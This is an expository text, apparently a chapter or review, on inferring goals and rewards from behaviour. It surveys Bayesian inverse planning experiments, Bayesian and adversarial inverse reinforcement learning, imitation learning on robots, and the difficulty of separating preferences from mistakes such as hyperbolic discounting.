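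Knowing that an agent changed its mind on one journey does little to help predict the next. M2 and H treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal and predicted more such changes, while M1 always predicted the direct path. M3 could infer a stop that the agent intended to make on every journey. A commuter who strays once from the shortest way home may have been daydreaming, but one who detours past the same shop on the way home from both the office and the dentist probably wants something there.

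Bayes' theorem shows how quickly such evidence can build up. Suppose the prior probability of a subgoal is 0.6, the value that best fitted people's inferences, and is spread evenly over the 136 squares of this maze. The odds that the agent has a subgoal at one particular square, rather than none, then start at 1 to 91. If the detour through that square costs 3 more than the direct route, an agent with β = 1 and no subgoal would take it on one trip in 21, while an agent with that subgoal would take it every time. After one detour the odds are still about 4 to 1 against the subgoal, but after two they are 5 to 1 in favour, and after three about 100 to 1.

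People's predictions followed this pattern. They inferred a subgoal more readily when the detour was long, and more confidently after seeing several journeys. They did not infer one when a wall could explain the detour.

### How much the experiments establish

H came within 0.01 of the best model in the first experiment. Baker and colleagues reply that the two models agree wherever an agent takes a single shortest path, and that all of H's large errors come from the stimuli designed to separate them. That is a fair answer, but it means the case against H there depends on a small part of the data.

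Baker and colleagues built H by setting γ to 1 in M2, so it still uses the planned route around the walls to interpret the latest move. Comparing H with M2 therefore tests whether people remember the earlier path. The comparison is much weaker evidence on whether people think about plans, because both models assume that they do.

A second worry is that M2 fit best in two experiments and M3 in the other. A good fit is weaker evidence if researchers can choose a new kind of goal for each experiment. Baker and colleagues suggest that the viewers themselves chose the kind of goal that made best sense of what they saw. To check this, the researchers calculated how probable each model made the aliens' paths, without using anyone's ratings. M2 explained the paths best in the first two experiments and M3 in the third, as in the table. This answers much of the objection, but the second experiment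 reused the paths from the first, so there were only two independent checks.

The researchers also gave the models information that the viewers lacked, namely that diagonal steps were penalised more than straight ones and that the aliens' moves always succeeded. Baker and colleagues argue that people bring such assumptions to any scene with an agent in it. The infant studies make this plausible, but Baker and colleagues say that future research should test the assumptions directly. The researchers did tell the viewers that they were watching intelligent beings with goals. Outside a laboratory, an observer may first have to work out whether a moving thing has a goal.

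A model can correlate highly with average ratings without describing any single viewer, just as one set of weights can fail to describe any single taxi driver. If half the viewers followed H and half never changed their minds, their average could resemble M2. The mazes are also an easy case, because people walk efficiently to places they can see and distance is an obvious measure of effort. The results may not carry over to choosing a career or a marriage, where neither the options nor their drawbacks are visible.

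Even a model that fit people's judgements perfectly would not show how they infer goals. They may apply a theory that agents act rationally, or imagine themselves in the agent's position and see which goal would make them move that way. Baker and colleagues note that their models are compatible with both accounts. They propose measuring how people plan their own routes in a maze, then testing whether those habits predict how the same people interpret other people's movements.

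### From three letters to a whole reward function

The viewers in the first two experiments had an enormous advantage over most users of IRL, because they had only to choose between three letters. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), applied the same reasoning to complete reward functions. The observer starts with a prior probability for every possible reward R and multiplies it by the softmax probability of each observed action:

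P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Π [exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′))]

The product runs over the observed actions, and Q* is Q for an agent whose reward is R.

Suppose an observer considers three equally probable candidates for the rewards of rooms 1 and 2 in the two-room flat: 0.3 and 0.4, 0 and 1, or −1 and 1. With β = 1, if the observer sees the agent in room 2 ten times and it chooses to stay seven times, the candidates' probabilities become 27%, 51% and 22%. The second candidate is the most likely, but the observer can see that much uncertainty remains after ten choices. If the agent had stayed all ten times, the probability of the third candidate, −1 and 1, would have risen to 86%.

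Ng and Russell's linear programme penalised large rewards and returned a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, this function is the most probable one under a Laplace prior, which treats small rewards as more likely than large ones. The penalty was therefore an assumption about what demonstrators probably want. In the Bayesian version, an observer has to state this assumption and can change it. For a navigation task, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior in which most states have low rewards and a few have high ones.

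A machine may have to act while several rewards still fit the evidence. For any fixed policy, value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the policy's average value over all the candidates equals its value under their average. The machine can therefore get the best expected result by planning for the average reward. In the flat, after the seven stays, the three candidates average about −0.1 for room 1 and 0.8 for room 2, so the machine should go to room 2. The average is a sound guide to action, but it may not match any of the candidates. If a person is equally likely to love only opera or only football, the average reward describes someone who likes both.

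There are far too many possible rewards to list, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward and repeatedly proposes a move to a nearby one. It accepts or rejects each move according to how probable the new reward is relative to the old one. After enough steps, the rewards it visits approximate the full distribution over rewards. It saves time by keeping the current best policy and recomputing it only when the new reward makes some other action better.

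There is a proof that the number of steps grows reasonably slowly for a uniform prior if the rewards are small enough. But the proof wrongly treats the denominator of the softmax formula as the same for every reward. Raising every reward by 5 multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the probability doesn't change. If the denominator were constant, the increase would look like better evidence.

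Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two imperfect demonstrators. One had learned by trial and error without reaching the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's method, and led to better policies. The comparison somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, since Ng and Russell had designed their basic algorithm for an optimal demonstrator.

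### Choosing what to watch

An observer who knows what is still uncertain can ask for the most useful demonstration. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) let the program choose a starting state, and the demonstrator acts from there. They aim for a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that its expected loss, compared with the best policy, is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

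Bajgar and colleagues show that requesting demonstrations from the states where the demonstrator's next action is hardest to predict can fail badly. Their test grid contains a "jail" that the agent cannot leave. All actions there are equally good, so a softmax demonstrator always picks between them at random. An earlier method that looked for unpredictable actions kept selecting the jail for demonstrations and learned nothing.

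Bajgar and colleagues instead request demonstrations where they would reveal most about the program's possible mistakes. If an action is worth either 5 or 7 and the alternative is worth 1, the best action is already clear. A demonstration is more useful in a state with two actions that are each worth either 2 or 3, since either action could be better. Researchers who want to measure the reward itself might still care about the difference between 5 and 7, so Bajgar and colleagues provide a second rule for them. On the grid with the jail, both rules led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials.

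On grids of 100 squares with random rewards and only two possible starting points, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the PAC standard, with ε and δ both at 0.1, within fifty queries, each revealing one action. On another grid, where the agent could start anywhere, an older method that targets the risk of large losses did about as well.

Bajgar and colleagues also proved the first guarantee of this kind for demonstrators who make softmax choices, an upper limit on the expected number of queries. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4 and γ = 0.9, with the same ε and δ, the limit is about 1.5 trillion. The theorem therefore shows that the learning will end, but the limit is too large to help in planning how much of a demonstrator's time is needed.

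### What the agent knows and what it gives up

An observer can infer how much someone wants a thing from the effort they make to get it. If a child walks ten minutes past a free apple to get a pear, the pear must be worth at least ten minutes' walk more to that child than the apple. If the pear is nearer, the same choice is much less informative. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016) call this everyday reasoning the naive utility calculus. Observers assume that others choose the action with the greatest reward minus cost, and infer the rewards from what they know of the costs. Liu and Spelke report that five-year-olds reason in this way, but their experiments varied only the costs. When they wrote, it was still an open question whether infants also weigh costs against rewards.

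The child might also have missed the apple. Suppose that Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf, an example from de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that Ben wants anchovies and a 5% chance that he misreads a label, the probability that he wants them is

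(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

If Ben has often complained about anchovies and the prior is 1%, the posterior probability falls to about 16%, and a mistake becomes the more likely explanation.

Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, extended inverse planning to cases where the agent sees only part of the situation and acts on its beliefs about the rest. He replaced the MDP with a partially observable one, so the observer infers the agent's beliefs and desires together. Baker claims that observers explain behaviour by finding the beliefs and desires that would make it look most rational, which doesn't require people to be rational.

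Engineers have adopted a similar idea. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) assumes that an agent acts optimally according to its own model of the task, which may be wrong. An observer who ignores that possibility will wrongly attribute the effects of false beliefs to the agent's desires. But allowing for false beliefs makes the agent's goal more ambiguous, because almost any action makes sense given a strange enough belief. To narrow the possibilities, the observer needs other evidence about what the agent could see or was likely to know.

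De Font-Reaulx is more concerned with preferences that people never have occasion to act on. Most people would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, but few have ever shown this by their behaviour. Others can predict the preference anyway, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values, such as health. De Font-Reaulx therefore proposes inferring some values from others. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, an observer should conclude that she wants to avoid flu, and could then predict how she would respond to other risks of catching it. A program that only attached a reward to being vaccinated would miss her wish to avoid flu.

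De Font-Reaulx argues for the proposal but does not test it on people or machines. An ordinary MDP can also express Miriam's reasons if its states include flu, since the Q-value of vaccination then includes the benefit of avoiding flu. De Font-Reaulx accepts that such models could work. But the observer must already know which consequences to include, and must still decide whether Miriam fears flu or only wants to satisfy her employer.

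### Helping and hindering

Some goals concern another person's goal, such as helping them reach it or getting in their way. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) summarises studies in which infants watched puppets try to climb a hill, open a box or recover a ball. Other puppets helped or got in the way, and the infants preferred to look at and reach for the helpers.

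Movement alone can be a poor clue to a person's goal. *Theory-Based Social Goal Inference* (Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2008) describes someone trapped in a corner who can escape only by running towards and past the pursuer they want to avoid. A model of planning can handle this case, unlike a rule that people avoid what they move away from.

Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), gave a simple definition of helping. The reward of agent j depends on the reward that agent i can expect:

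R_j = ρ × expected value of R_i − cost of j's action

Agent j helps i if ρ is positive and hinders i if ρ is negative. The larger ρ is in either direction, the more trouble j will take to do so. Suppose that moving a boulder lowers j's own reward by 3 and raises i's by 2. Then j gains overall by moving it only if ρ is above 1.5. The model infers both agents' goals together, so the observer doesn't need to know in advance what i wants.

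Twenty adults watched 96 clips of a large agent and a small one in a maze with a flower, a tree and sometimes a boulder. The large agent could push the boulder and the small agent. Viewers judged whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was helping or hindering the small one. It could help in different ways, such as clearing a path, pushing the small agent to its goal or stepping aside. The predictions of an inverse planning model correlated with people's judgments at 0.83, compared with 0.77 for a model based on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents.

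The overall gap is modest, though Ullman and colleagues found clearer differences when they separated social goals from goals about objects. Inverse planning reached 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. The researchers fitted the cue model directly to the viewers' answers, which makes it fairly hard to beat. They also chose ranges for some of the planning model's parameters because those ranges fitted the data well.

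The value of ρ is meaningful only if the two agents' rewards share a scale. Doubling every number in the small agent's reward would halve the ρ needed to explain the same help. Ullman and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that each move subtracts 1 from either agent's reward, which is reasonable for two shapes in a maze. With real people, a step that is almost effortless for one may be painful for the other, and an observer could not tell from their movements alone how to compare the two.

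## A robot arm that learns to place dishes and pour

When a robot arm lowers a plate into a rack, nobody has exact equations for the friction and contact forces, whereas an observer of a maze or road map knows where every move leads. There is also no ready list of features like the lanes of a highway. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, adapted maximum entropy IRL to these conditions and tested it on a PR2, a research robot. They also wrote a reward for the plate task by hand, but with it the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate.

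### Learning a cost through practice

Robotics researchers usually work with costs, which are negative rewards. Finn and colleagues assumed, as in the taxi model, that a demonstrator produces a motion τ with probability

P(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

Here τ is a complete record of the arm's states and motor commands over five seconds, or 100 time steps. A neural network computes the cost of each step, and c(τ) is the total. Z is the sum of exp(−c) over every possible motion. On a road map, a computer can find Z by working back from the destination. Without a model of the arm it can't, so Finn and colleagues estimated Z from M motions that the robot actually performed:

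Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ)

where q(τ) is the probability that the robot's policy produces τ. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the robot tries some motions more often than others. This technique, importance sampling, works well only if the robot tries the motions that contribute most to the sum.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible motions, one good one with a cost of 0 and 999 bad ones with a cost of 10 each. The true Z is 1 + 999e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.045. A robot that picks 100 motions at random has about a 90% chance of missing the good one, which makes its estimate 0.045, 23 times too small. If it picks the good motion once, its estimate is about 10, almost ten times too large. A robot that picks the good motion half the time usually gets within about 10% of the true value.

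The robot therefore needs a decent policy to learn the cost, and a decent cost to learn the policy. Guided cost learning improves them in turn:

1. The robot performs a few motions with its present policy, which at first roughly follows the average demonstration.
2. The program estimates Z from these motions and all the earlier ones.
3. It adjusts the network to lower the cost of the demonstrations and raise the cost of the robot's own motions. It raises the cost most for motions that look cheap relative to how often the robot tries them.
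4. It changes the policy to reduce the new cost, and returns to step 1.

For step 4, the program fits a linear model of how the arm responds near its recent motions. The model is reliable only near those motions, so each round can change the policy only slightly. Guided cost learning makes one of these small improvements for each new cost, whereas Rust's method solved a whole planning problem each time. With guided cost learning, the arm learned the plate task from 90 practice motions.

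The networks for the simulated tasks had about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters, far more than a few dozen demonstrations can determine. Finn and colleagues therefore added two penalties. One discourages abrupt changes in how fast the cost rises or falls over time. Without it, a simulated arm failed to push a peg into a hole. The other favors a cost that falls steadily during a demonstration, on the assumption that a person placing a plate keeps getting closer to the goal.

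### Plates and almonds

People demonstrated both tasks by guiding the robot's arm by hand. They placed the plate at nine positions along a 43-centimetre dish rack, and the robot then had to place it at a tenth position between them. An attempt counted as a success if the plate ended up unbroken in the correct slot. The paper's main text lists 25 to 30 demonstrations for each task, but its appendix lists only 20 for the plate.

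The pouring task used 30 demonstrations, each with the target cup in a different place within an area of 28 by 13 centimetres. The robot held a cup of 15 almonds, and its score was the share that landed in the target cup. It could locate the target cup only through visual features, which a separate network had learned from 3,000 camera images.

The main comparison was with relative entropy IRL. It used the same kind of neural network but did not improve its policy between rounds of practice, so all its samples came from one distribution.

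| Method | Plate | Almonds |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy IRL | 0% | 10% |
| Guided cost learning, policy trained along with the cost | 100% | 84.7% |
| Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished cost | 100% | 34% |
| Guided cost learning with a simpler cost, no neural network | – | 0% |

In the first of the two middle rows, the robot practised with the cup in its new position while the program went on adjusting the cost. In the second, the program trained a new policy on a cost it had already learned and no longer changed. With the cost fixed, most of the success at pouring disappeared. Finn and colleagues concluded that the costs for complex skills explain the demonstrations only locally, and that a user can keep the policy and discard the cost. The policy is enough for getting almonds into a cup, but this means the method had not found a general description of what the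 demonstrator was trying to do.

The method also relied on more human design than "no hand-made features" suggests. For the plate, the network's inputs were the gripper's position and velocity relative to the target slot, so it did not have to learn that the slot mattered. When Finn and colleagues tried to learn a cost function directly from image pixels, too many functions fitted the data and the attempt failed.

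### A policy without a reward

A user who wants only a policy may not need to learn a cost first. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) presents a way to skip that step. Its theory uses a policy's occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. This equals the policy's feature expectations when every state-action pair has its own feature.

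Ho and Ermon proved that, when the cost can take any form, inferring it by the maximum causal entropy method and then training a policy on it produces exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The costs act like the multipliers in the taxi model, which only make the totals match. A program can therefore try to match the occupancy measure directly.

An exact match is impractical, because a few demonstrations leave most combinations of state and action unvisited, and the robot would have to avoid them all. The method, known as GAIL, uses a looser test. A second neural network, the classifier, estimates the probability D(s, a) that an action came from the robot rather than the demonstrator. The robot learns to minimize log D, so it comes to prefer actions that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. The program trains the two networks in alternation, as in the generative adversarial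 networks that produce realistic images.

Suppose that in some state the demonstrator turns left 80% of the time and the robot 50%. If both visit the state equally often, the best classifier assigns a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.38 that a left turn came from the robot, and 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.71 that a right turn did. A left turn then has a cost of −0.96 and a right turn −0.34, so the robot starts to turn left more often. When it reaches 80%, both probabilities are 0.5 and both costs are −0.69.

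At that point the classifier's final cost no longer ranks any behaviour above another, so a robot trained on it in a new environment wouldn't learn to do anything in particular. The earlier cost wouldn't help either, since a robot that kept minimising it would always turn left.

### A reward that survives the loss of two legs

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the classifier so that a reward would remain at the end. In their method, AIRL, the probability that an action came from the demonstrator is

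D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where π is the robot's policy, which the program knows, and f is what the network learns. In the last example, f ends up as log 0.8 for left and log 0.2 for right, even though the classifier can no longer tell robot from demonstrator. But this f merely restates the demonstrator's policy, so Fu and colleagues split it into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

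The second part, h, has the form of potential shaping and is meant to absorb any shaping, leaving g as the reward. They proved that, at the end of ideal training, g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, each action has a single certain outcome, and the dynamics are what they call decomposable. The proof also assumes that the demonstrator makes softmax choices with a known β.

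Two states are linked if the agent could reach both in one step from the same starting state. Decomposability holds if chains of these links connect all the states. It fails for a piece on a chessboard that must move one square horizontally or vertically every turn. Each move takes the piece to a square of the opposite colour, so the squares it can reach from any one starting square are all the same colour, and no link joins a white square to a black one. The observer therefore could not tell how rewards on white squares compare with those on black ones. The condition would hold if the piece could also stay where it is.

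The two-room flat meets the conditions if the agent's reward depends only on which room it is in. AIRL would then rule out the misleading reward for pressing buttons, because pressing a button is an action, but it would do so even if the demonstrator really did enjoy pressing them. Motor effort is a more practical example of a penalty that depends on actions. In a standard test with a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 when the reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could not, compared with 1,811 for the demonstrator.

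Fu and colleagues then tested whether rewards learned in one environment worked in another. In the first test, they moved the walls of a small maze to block the old route. In the second, they shrank and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after it had learned to run. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
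| AIRL, reward based on states | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward based on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL, original policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

With the state-based reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl forward on its hind legs. Its score was only about 41% of what the true reward produced, but every other imitation method in the test failed to move it forward. The comparison with GAIL is uneven, because the AIRL robots could be trained in the new environment and GAIL's policy could not. That can't explain the whole difference, since AIRL with an action-based reward could also be trained there and still failed.

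*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has since studied the condition on the dynamics and how AIRL's rewards work with different methods of training a policy. It proposes combining these methods to improve transfer.

### Do copying errors add up?

Fu and colleagues found almost no difference between AIRL and GAIL when the environment stayed the same. Many engineers only want a robot that does its job in a familiar setting, and behavioural cloning is much simpler than either method. The traditional argument against cloning is that its errors compound.

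Suppose a cloned policy makes an error with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations that the demonstrator visited. Its first error takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case it is wrong at every step from then on. An error at the first of T steps then spoils T steps, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. For small ε, the expected number of wrong steps is about

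ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

With ε = 0.0001, that is 0.5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and 50 in a task of 1,000. If the robot could always get back on course immediately, the numbers would be 0.01 and 0.1.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) proposes a remedy called DAgger. The robot acts, the demonstrator gives the right action for each situation the robot reached, and the robot adds those answers to its training data. Errors then grow in proportion to T if the robot can recover from a wrong action. If it can't, as when it has broken a plate, the advice may be worthless. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, asking the demonstrator cannot improve on cloning.

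Cloning's loss in value may also grow more slowly than T². Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied policies trained to maximise the log probability of the demonstrator's actions, a common method of cloning. They assumed that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, and that the policy applies one rule at every step and is flexible enough to represent the demonstrator. Under these assumptions, the loss grows only in proportion to T, or not at all if the total reward for a task has a fixed maximum. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make cloning worse.

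A program imitating the Atari player can pick exactly the right button from a short list, but a robot arm's motor commands are continuous quantities, so an imitator's commands are almost always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the demonstrator is simple and the machine settles down by itself after a small push.

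Their proof uses two machines that look the same in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections when something goes wrong. A robot that copies the corrections for one machine will destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe, because both machines settle by themselves, but it would not be copying the demonstrator. In a simulation of such a machine, doing nothing eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

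Two techniques already popular with robot engineers reduced the problem. With action chunking, the robot chooses several actions at once and carries them out before observing again. Diffusion policies produce actions by gradually refining random noise, so they can represent several different ways of doing a task. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. But if the machine does not settle by itself, a method that learns only from demonstrations and doesn't know the machine's dynamics cannot avoid exponential growth in errors.

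Given that last result, the argument about compounding errors applies to IRL as much as to cloning, unless the IRL program can practise. Guided cost learning and GAIL avoid the problem because the robot acts, sees where it ends up, and corrects itself. DAgger also provides practice, but a person has to label the correct action for the situations the robot reaches. An inferred reward is useful because it lets the robot judge its practice without a person's help.

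### What practice is worth

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning on nine simulated tasks. The table shows four of them, and higher scores are better. Each trajectory contained about 50 state-action pairs.

| Task | Trajectories | Cloning | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Half-cheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
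| Half-cheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL needed far fewer demonstrations than cloning for walking and running. On Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target, cloning did better with the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations. With more demonstrations, cloning caught up with GAIL on the hopper and closed much of the gap on the half-cheetah.

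GAIL needed practice to gain its advantage over cloning, which used none. For the humanoid, it practised for 1,500 rounds of 50,000 steps, or 75 million steps in total. At the 20 commands per second of Finn and colleagues' robot, that would take 43 days without a break. GAIL's large leads over cloning also depend on having few demonstrations. *Benchmark Summary*, which covers tests of the open-source imitation library, reports that cloning averages 0.93 on five simulated tasks, where 0 is random behaviour and 1 matches the demonstrator.

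Learning on real robots has become much faster. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) gave a robot recordings of what a task looks like, without the motor commands. While practising, the robot learned a reward and a model for predicting the results of its actions, and used both to plan. In under 40 minutes, it learned to pick up an object and put it in place, succeeding 82% of the time.

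With the same number of demonstrations and the same amount of practice, cloning reached 12% and ordinary reinforcement learning 0%. Cloning also received the demonstrator's actions, and reinforcement learning received a reward; the IRL robot received neither. Some of the IRL robot's advantage probably came from planning with the predictive model, and these figures don't separate that from the effect of the inferred reward. They also provide little evidence about cloning from a very large set of demonstrations, which is how training now begins for most general-purpose robot policies.

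### The large robot policies of 2025 and 2026

Simchowitz and colleagues describe imitation as the pre-eminent technique for learning to control robots, and include large robot models among its uses. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Language and Action*, explain how it works when a person instructs the robot in words. The model trains on demonstrations labelled with commands and learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the camera images and the command. This training does not require anyone to infer what the demonstrator wanted. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, treat the resulting vision-language-action models as a leading example of the move towards single systems that turn sensor readings directly into actions.

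The survey *Physical AI* (2026) defends copying against the older criticism. It notes that a robot can predict recorded actions accurately and still fail when it acts on its own, but attributes such failures to gaps in the data, training choices and differences between training and use, not to supervised learning itself. It adds that policies trained on human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not.

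This strongly supports starting with cloning. If a company can collect thousands of demonstrations that cover the situations its robot will meet, inferring a reward adds work and a new source of error. The case for cloning is weaker when demonstrations are scarce, as in Han and colleagues' experiment, or when the robot's body or surroundings change, as with the disabled ant.

Learned rewards might also help a robot recover from errors. If someone knocks the arm ten centimetres sideways, a cloned policy may have no similar example to follow, but the robot can still use a reward that measures progress towards the slot to work out which motions help. This works only if the reward is accurate in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, and Finn and colleagues' cost function for pouring was often inaccurate there. Engineers can instead have people step in and correct the robot, then train it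 on the corrections. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) combines such corrections with cloning.

The same paper cites some of the growing number of reward models for robots. SARM accounts for the stages of a long task, Robometer learns from comparisons between trajectories, and Rank2Reward learns from video. These models usually measure how well a robot is doing a task. They aren't designed to explain why a particular person did it in a particular way, so they serve only part of IRL's original aim.

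A reward could also let a robot do better than its demonstrator. A policy cloned from someone who always hesitates before lowering a plate will hesitate too. With a reward for getting the plate safely into the rack, the robot could learn through practice that it doesn't need the pause. GAIL isn't designed to find this improvement, because it trains the robot to match the demonstrator. But the person may have been waiting for the plate to stop swinging, so improving on a demonstration requires working out which parts of it were mistakes.

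## Demonstrators who make mistakes: can preferences be told apart from errors?

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) studies how an observer might separate what people want from what tempts them. In one example, someone sets out for lunch at a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Because the walker ended up with a doughnut, an observer who assumes softmax choice and ordinary discounting will probably conclude that the walker prefers doughnuts. But the walker ignored another branch of the same doughnut chain that was slightly nearer the starting point, and this observer can explain the odd route only as chance.

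### Temptation

Many psychologists think that people discount the future hyperbolically. A reward that arrives after a delay d then counts for

1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value, where k sets how steeply the person discounts. Someone who discounts in this way may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at the café is worth 11. At the start, the café is 9 steps away and the two doughnut shops are 5 and 6 steps away, with the second on the road to the café. The café's discounted value is 11/10 = 1.1, while the doughnut shops' are 1 and about 0.86, so the walker heads for the café. At the door of the second shop, a doughnut is worth the full 6 and the café, three steps further on, is worth only 11/4 = 2.75, so the walker goes in. Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, because the café would be worth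 (11/6)γ³ times as much as that doughnut at both points.

An observer who knows the distances, k and the value of a doughnut can infer a range for the café's value from the walk. If the café were worth less than 10, the walker would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more than 24, the walker would have resisted the doughnut. Any value in between explains the walk, and all of these values are higher than the doughnut's.

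Evans and colleagues call this walker naive for not foreseeing the change of heart. A sophisticated walker does foresee it, and may take a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. Their program uses Bayes' theorem to weigh possible explanations of the walker's behaviour, including both types of walker, false beliefs, different preferences and noise. They gave it three walks, two ending at the doughnut shop and one reaching the café by the longer route. Without hyperbolic discounting, the program inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. With hyperbolic discounting included, it put the probability that the walker preferred the café at 0.59.

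Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also thought that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues report a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but with 50 people that is one standard error. The 95% margin is about 14 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The result still suggests that many people do more than count visits.

In another experiment, 120 people had already seen the walker go to the café twice. They rated temptation as the best explanation of the walk to the doughnut shop, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the long way round. People without this background more often suggested a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer shop was open, or a preference for one branch over the other. The program agreed with these people on the three leading explanations of each walk.

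Knowing that someone discounts hyperbolically is not enough to determine what they want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person who gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for working out and 30 for the later benefit. With k = 1, a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. The plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 in advance, so the person joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. It is unclear whether the "best" policy for this person includes the workout. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer generally can't identify the correct optimal policy from the behaviour of agents who don't discount exponentially, even if the observer knows exactly how they discount.

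### Every reward fits

Evans and colleagues could separate preferences from temptation because they had decided in advance which mistakes to consider. In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong examined what an observer can infer without such a decision in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treated behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all of the person's biases. The observer sees only the policy.

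Suppose that the observer knows exactly what the walker would do in every situation. All of these explanations fit perfectly:

- The walker values healthy food but gives in to temptation.
- The walker has exactly the opposite values, and a planner that reverses them before doing what the first planner would do.
- The walker is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the walker in fact does, and 0 for anything else.
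- The walker is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst action, and gets −1 for doing what the walker does.
- The walker wants nothing, and has an indifferent planner that produces this policy whatever the reward.

The indifferent planner makes the general proof very short. It produces the same policy whatever the reward, so it can be paired with any reward function. Every reward function is therefore compatible with every policy.

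Watching a demonstrator in more environments can narrow the possible rewards if the demonstrator is perfect, but it doesn't help here. The reversed explanation makes the same predictions as the original in every environment, because its two minus signs always cancel. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever policy a machine adopts, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward that fits the evidence.

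### Why simplicity does not help

The usual scientific preference for simple explanations does not rule out contrived-looking ones such as the indifferent planner. Mindermann and Armstrong measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and reward, and the contrived explanations are very simple by this measure.

A program that describes the walker's real values and weaknesses contains a reward and a planner, and running the planner on the reward produces the walker's policy. A few more instructions turn that policy into an indifferent planner, or into a reward of 1 for following it. The contrived explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than any explanation that fits, including the reasonable one. The reversed explanation adds only the two minus signs to the reasonable one.

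How large a difference "slightly" allows depends on the programming language. In a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit advantage would make one explanation about 1,000 times as likely as another. The proof doesn't rule out such an advantage for the reasonable explanation.

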